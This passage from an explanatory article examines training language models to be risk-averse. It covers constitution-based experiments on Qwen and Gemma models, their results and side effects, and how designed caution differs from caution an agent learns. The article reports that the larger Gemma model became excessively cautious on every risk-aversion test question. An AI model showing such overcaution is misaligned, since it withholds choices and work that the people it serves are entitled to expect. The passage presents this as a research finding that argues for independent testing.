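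The results depended on the model. On versions of the test with a changed format, the best-trained copies of two Qwen models gave the target answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked answers or on preferred answers. On two Gemma models, these simpler methods did as well or better. The Qwen scores come from the best of twelve constitutions, so the optimiser's curse may have inflated them, but because each score is based on roughly 270 questions, the inflation should be no more than about three percentage points.

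The training also had unintended effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to check how risk-averse it was, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Thornley is an author of the proposal and of both sets of experiments, so tests by independent researchers would be valuable.

### Designed and learned caution

When designers build in caution, they specify what the system should be cautious about, but caution that emerges during learning may depend on what the agent happened to experience. The learner in the first section estimated its slot machine at 3.75 after bad luck and mostly took the sure 5. If someone installs a second machine and the learner's starting estimate for it is 6, the learner will choose that machine over the sure 5 on 73% of trials, even if it can lose a thousand. The caution it learned from the first machine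 does not transfer to others. Inverse reward design tends to do the opposite, making a robot most cautious about what it knows least.

A designer can also inspect a pessimistic agent's models, the share of belief it covers and its reference point, and work out in advance which actions it will refuse. Nobody can do this for a learner whose caution is spread across thousands of estimates, and even an observer who has seen it refuse a hundred gambles may not know whether it would refuse the next.

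Risk-averse language models fall between these cases. Anyone can read the constitution that Dhoot and colleagues wrote, but training determines how closely a model follows it, and the larger Gemma model shows that a model's behaviour can differ from the text. Developers therefore have to test the trained model, including on types of gamble that were not in its training.
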